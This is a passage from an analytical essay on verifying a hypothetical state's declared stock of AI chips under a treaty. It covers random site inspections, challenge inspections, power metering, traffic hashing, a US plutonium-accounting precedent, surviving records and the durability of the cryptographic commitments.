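Another option is a single zero-knowledge proof that 40 entries both produce the published root and add up to the declared total. Perry and Zhukov's proofs check whether updates follow rules, so using them to add up a whole stock would extend their method. The same approach would work for regional totals.

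### Opening five sites, or ten

A correct sum shows that the list is consistent with the declaration, but the entries could still be false. Suppose that four of the 40 sites hold far more chips than Halvia has sealed in their entries. The neighbour picks five sites at random, Halvia opens them and inspectors visit. The chance that they miss all four false entries is:

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

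The inspectors therefore have a 43% chance of finding at least one. With ten sites they have a 70% chance:

| Sites opened and inspected | Chance of finding a lie if 1 entry is false | If 4 entries are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 43% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |

Halvia would do best to put all its extra chips at one listed site, although a very large site would be easier to spot by satellite.

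Neither side should be able to control the draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, uses a simple method to produce shared random numbers. Each side seals a number, then both numbers are revealed and combined. Neither side can control the result because each chooses its number without knowing the other's.

The draw has to use the numbered list. Five random points on a map with 151,200 would almost certainly all be empty.

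Inspectors would also have to arrive soon after the draw, because Halvia could remove two extra servers from a laboratory in an hour, though it could hardly empty a hall of several thousand chips overnight.

### A site missing from the list

Sampling can't find a site that Halvia left off its list. If Halvia had another 160,000 H100-equivalents in an unlisted complex, inspectors could visit all 40 listed sites and find every entry correct, and the sealed capacities would still add up to 40,000.

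A challenge can expose the omission. If the neighbour suspects the cluster in the valley, it sends Halvia the coordinates, and Halvia opens the outer layer of that leaf. If the leaf contains a site, the neighbour knows that Halvia declared it, and inspectors can check the details later. If the leaf is empty, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is happening there. Finding 3,000 chips at an undeclared point would prove that the declaration was false.

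Halvia might try to defeat challenges by entering every large building in the country as a site with no chips. Any building challenged would then be a declared site, and its inspection would have to wait. Halvia should therefore have to prove that any site it claims to have declared is one of the 40 numbered entries in the sum.

The neighbour could also abuse challenges by asking about one building after another until it reconstructed the list. An annual quota, like the one for challenge inspections in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would limit this.

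Challenges work only where someone already has a suspicion, so they would help much less against 160 small sites than against one large complex.

### Inside an opened site

Suppose the draw selects site 17, which Halvia's entry lists as having 3,000 H100s. Under managed access, Halvia would cover anything that showed the site's mission, and the inspectors would count the servers, identify the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the entry. After Halvia has removed its storage drives, the inspectors should also switch on a few machines and run a short speed test, because smugglers have already used dummy servers to fool inspectors. The inspectors wouldn't need to see any data or models, or learn which unit used the hall.

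They would also have to check for chips outside the hall they were shown. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a facility with its design, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms. At a data centre, inspectors could also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras could record whether anyone moved the chips, and inspectors could check the recordings on site.

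Some military sites would be hard to open even on these terms, because their location reveals their mission. But if Halvia could exempt its five most sensitive sites from the draw, it could limit its false entries to those sites.

### Power meters and traffic records

An inspection shows what is in the hall on one day, while a power meter can show whether the hall changed afterwards. At the usual ratio of about one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents, site 17 should draw no more than about 3 megawatts. If the meter records 4.5 megawatts for a month, Halvia has probably added machines.

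Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read such meters on site under escort, so that no meter has to send data out of the building. Halvia could take apart a random sample of the meters to check for spying equipment.

Meters are less good at measuring how much work the chips have done, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, the number format, the job and the temperature. Meta saw the speed of its Llama 3 training run vary by 1–2% with the time of day. A meter for a whole building is easy to install, but its reading includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately might require changes to the servers.

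A coarse power reading is enough to check a declared stock of chips. Halvia would probably prefer one too, because detailed readings can help show whether a cluster is training a model or running one. It could agree to disclose only the monthly peak. But inspectors would still have to return, because a meter wouldn't show that Halvia had replaced its H100s with faster chips that used the same power.

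Cankaya and colleagues propose a more ambitious record, made by a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world that would hash all traffic in both directions. The other party would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some of them and require the owner to produce the original data in a secure facility, where computers would check it against the owner's declared work. Optical splitters would let the owner see exactly what the device sent to the other party, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

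They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months, but the complete design still needs testing. The design assumes traffic like that of a commercial chatbot. A cheating owner might still hide some information in a model's ordinary answers, and the device does not address undeclared clusters.

Traffic records would add little to a declaration of totals, because they concern what the chips do. They could become useful if a later treaty restricted military uses of AI and its members wanted to examine earlier work. But Halvia would need to have stored everything its intelligence clusters sent and received, for as long as the agreement required. Few intelligence agencies would keep such an archive for a rival's benefit, let alone open it.

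### Plutonium totals that didn't balance

The United States has published totals for its nuclear materials that outsiders could test much later. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that the country had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium since the 1940s and still had 99.5 tonnes. The department gave figures for individual sites, but combined the plutonium in the armed forces' warheads with the stock at the Pantex weapons plant. In 2006 it released a similar account for highly enriched uranium, which put the stock at 740.7 tonnes as of 1996.

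The department had 2.8 tonnes less plutonium and 3.2 tonnes less highly enriched uranium than its records implied. It attributed the differences mostly to measurement problems and material left in equipment. The plutonium gap was only 2.5% of all the plutonium the country had acquired, but it would have been enough for 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the amount international inspectors treat as sufficient for one. A 2012 update reduced the plutonium gap to 2.4 tonnes.

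Outsiders could test part of such an account with "nuclear archaeology", which the physicist Steve Fetter proposed in 1993. Neutrons in a reactor change trace elements in its graphite. Scientists can measure those elements decades later to estimate how many neutrons the reactor produced over its lifetime, and therefore how much plutonium it could have made. The best estimates are accurate to within a few percent. That is several tonnes for a stock of about 100 tonnes, so the method could expose a very large lie but couldn't explain a gap of 2.8 tonnes.

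### Which computing records would survive

Chips leave no comparable trace. An old H100 may show some wear, but not how many operations it performed or for whom, and Halvia would probably have scrapped it long before 2037. Anyone who wanted to test the 2027 declaration then would have to rely mostly on documents and images:

| Record | What it could show in 2037 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' sales records and serial numbers | Chips sold to Halvia | Smuggled chips, or a chipmaker under Halvia's control |
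| Halvia's invoices and electricity bills | Spending on hardware and power | Halvia could forge them |
| Records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment | The size of its halls | They don't identify the chips |
| Archived satellite images | When large sites appeared or grew | Small sites and rented capacity |
| Certificates for scrapped chips | What Halvia retired | Someone may have kept or sold the chips |

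Baker and colleagues point out that forging financial documents is harder when employees can report it. Commitments would help too. If Halvia hashed its invoices, serial numbers and meter readings every month and published the hashes, it couldn't rewrite the original records in 2037 to fit new evidence. It could still forge them in 2027, but it would have to guess which foreign records might come to light over the next ten years.

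Even honest accounts would have gaps. Suppose suppliers' records show that Halvia should have 49,500 chips in 2027, but its sealed list contains 48,000. The missing 1,500 might have broken or been returned to the maker, or they might be in a hidden cluster. The parties would have to decide in advance how large a gap to accept, preferably as a number of chips rather than a percentage, because 2.5% would be 1,000 H100-equivalents for Halvia but 5,000 for Corvia. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 5,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

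### Whether the codes will last

A sealed list has to stay secret and unchangeable for years. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a joint statement that raised doubts about some widely used cryptography. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind it while testing unreleased AI models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency had called the discovery, which concerns algorithms now in use, new and valid.

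Outside experts have tried to work out which ones. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, used a warning from the US National Security Agency to infer that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because in its older guidance the agency already preferred the algorithms that Valsorda took as clues. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reported that the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, urged people to replace anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another common method.

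A weakness of this kind would affect some parts of Halvia's scheme more than others:

| Part of the scheme | What it relies on | What Halvia could do if that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of sealed entries | Hash functions | Replace entries after publishing the root |
| Pedersen codes | The difficulty of finding the exponent that links g and h | Open a code to show any capacity it liked |
| Perry and Zhukov's type of proof | Elliptic curves | Forge a proof of a rule or a sum |

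The joint statement doesn't mention hash functions. The post-quantum standards offer some indirect reassurance, because they use the SHA-2 and SHA-3 families of hash functions, and one standard depends almost entirely on them. If the standards are unaffected, the hash functions probably are too.

The Pedersen codes look riskier, because they rely on the same kind of problem as elliptic curves. If Halvia learned to solve it in 2035, it could open its 2027 codes with false capacities. But a zero-knowledge proof of the sum has to resist forgery only on the day the neighbour receives it. Halvia's neighbour would therefore be wise to insist on a hash tree for the entries and use the less certain mathematics only for the proof.

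Hash functions can also fail. According to Philippe and colleagues, the usual failure is that someone finds two files with the same code, as researchers eventually did for the older function SHA-1. Such a discovery in 2031 wouldn't by itself let Halvia replace a list it had sealed in 2027. But if Halvia had secretly known how to do this in 2027, it could have prepared two lists with the same root and later opened whichever suited it.

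One defence is to use two hash functions. Perry and Zhukov place an American code and a Russian code for the same data side by side, so a cheat would have to find two files that match under both. This protects secrecy less well, because a rival could recover the data by breaking either code. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that both prevent cheating and keep the data secret as long as one of the functions is sound.

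They also suggest making new commitments with other hash functions if doubts arise about the current one. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, similarly emphasises being able to change algorithms over trusting any one of them. Halvia would have to renew its commitments while the old hash function was still secure, because once it was broken, Halvia could pass off a new list as the old one.

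A newer algorithm isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Perry and Zhukov note that replacing SHA-256 with Poseidon, a newer hash function, would make parts of their proofs more than a hundred times simpler. But researchers have had about 20 more years to attack SHA-256, and Halvia can wait 33 minutes for a proof.
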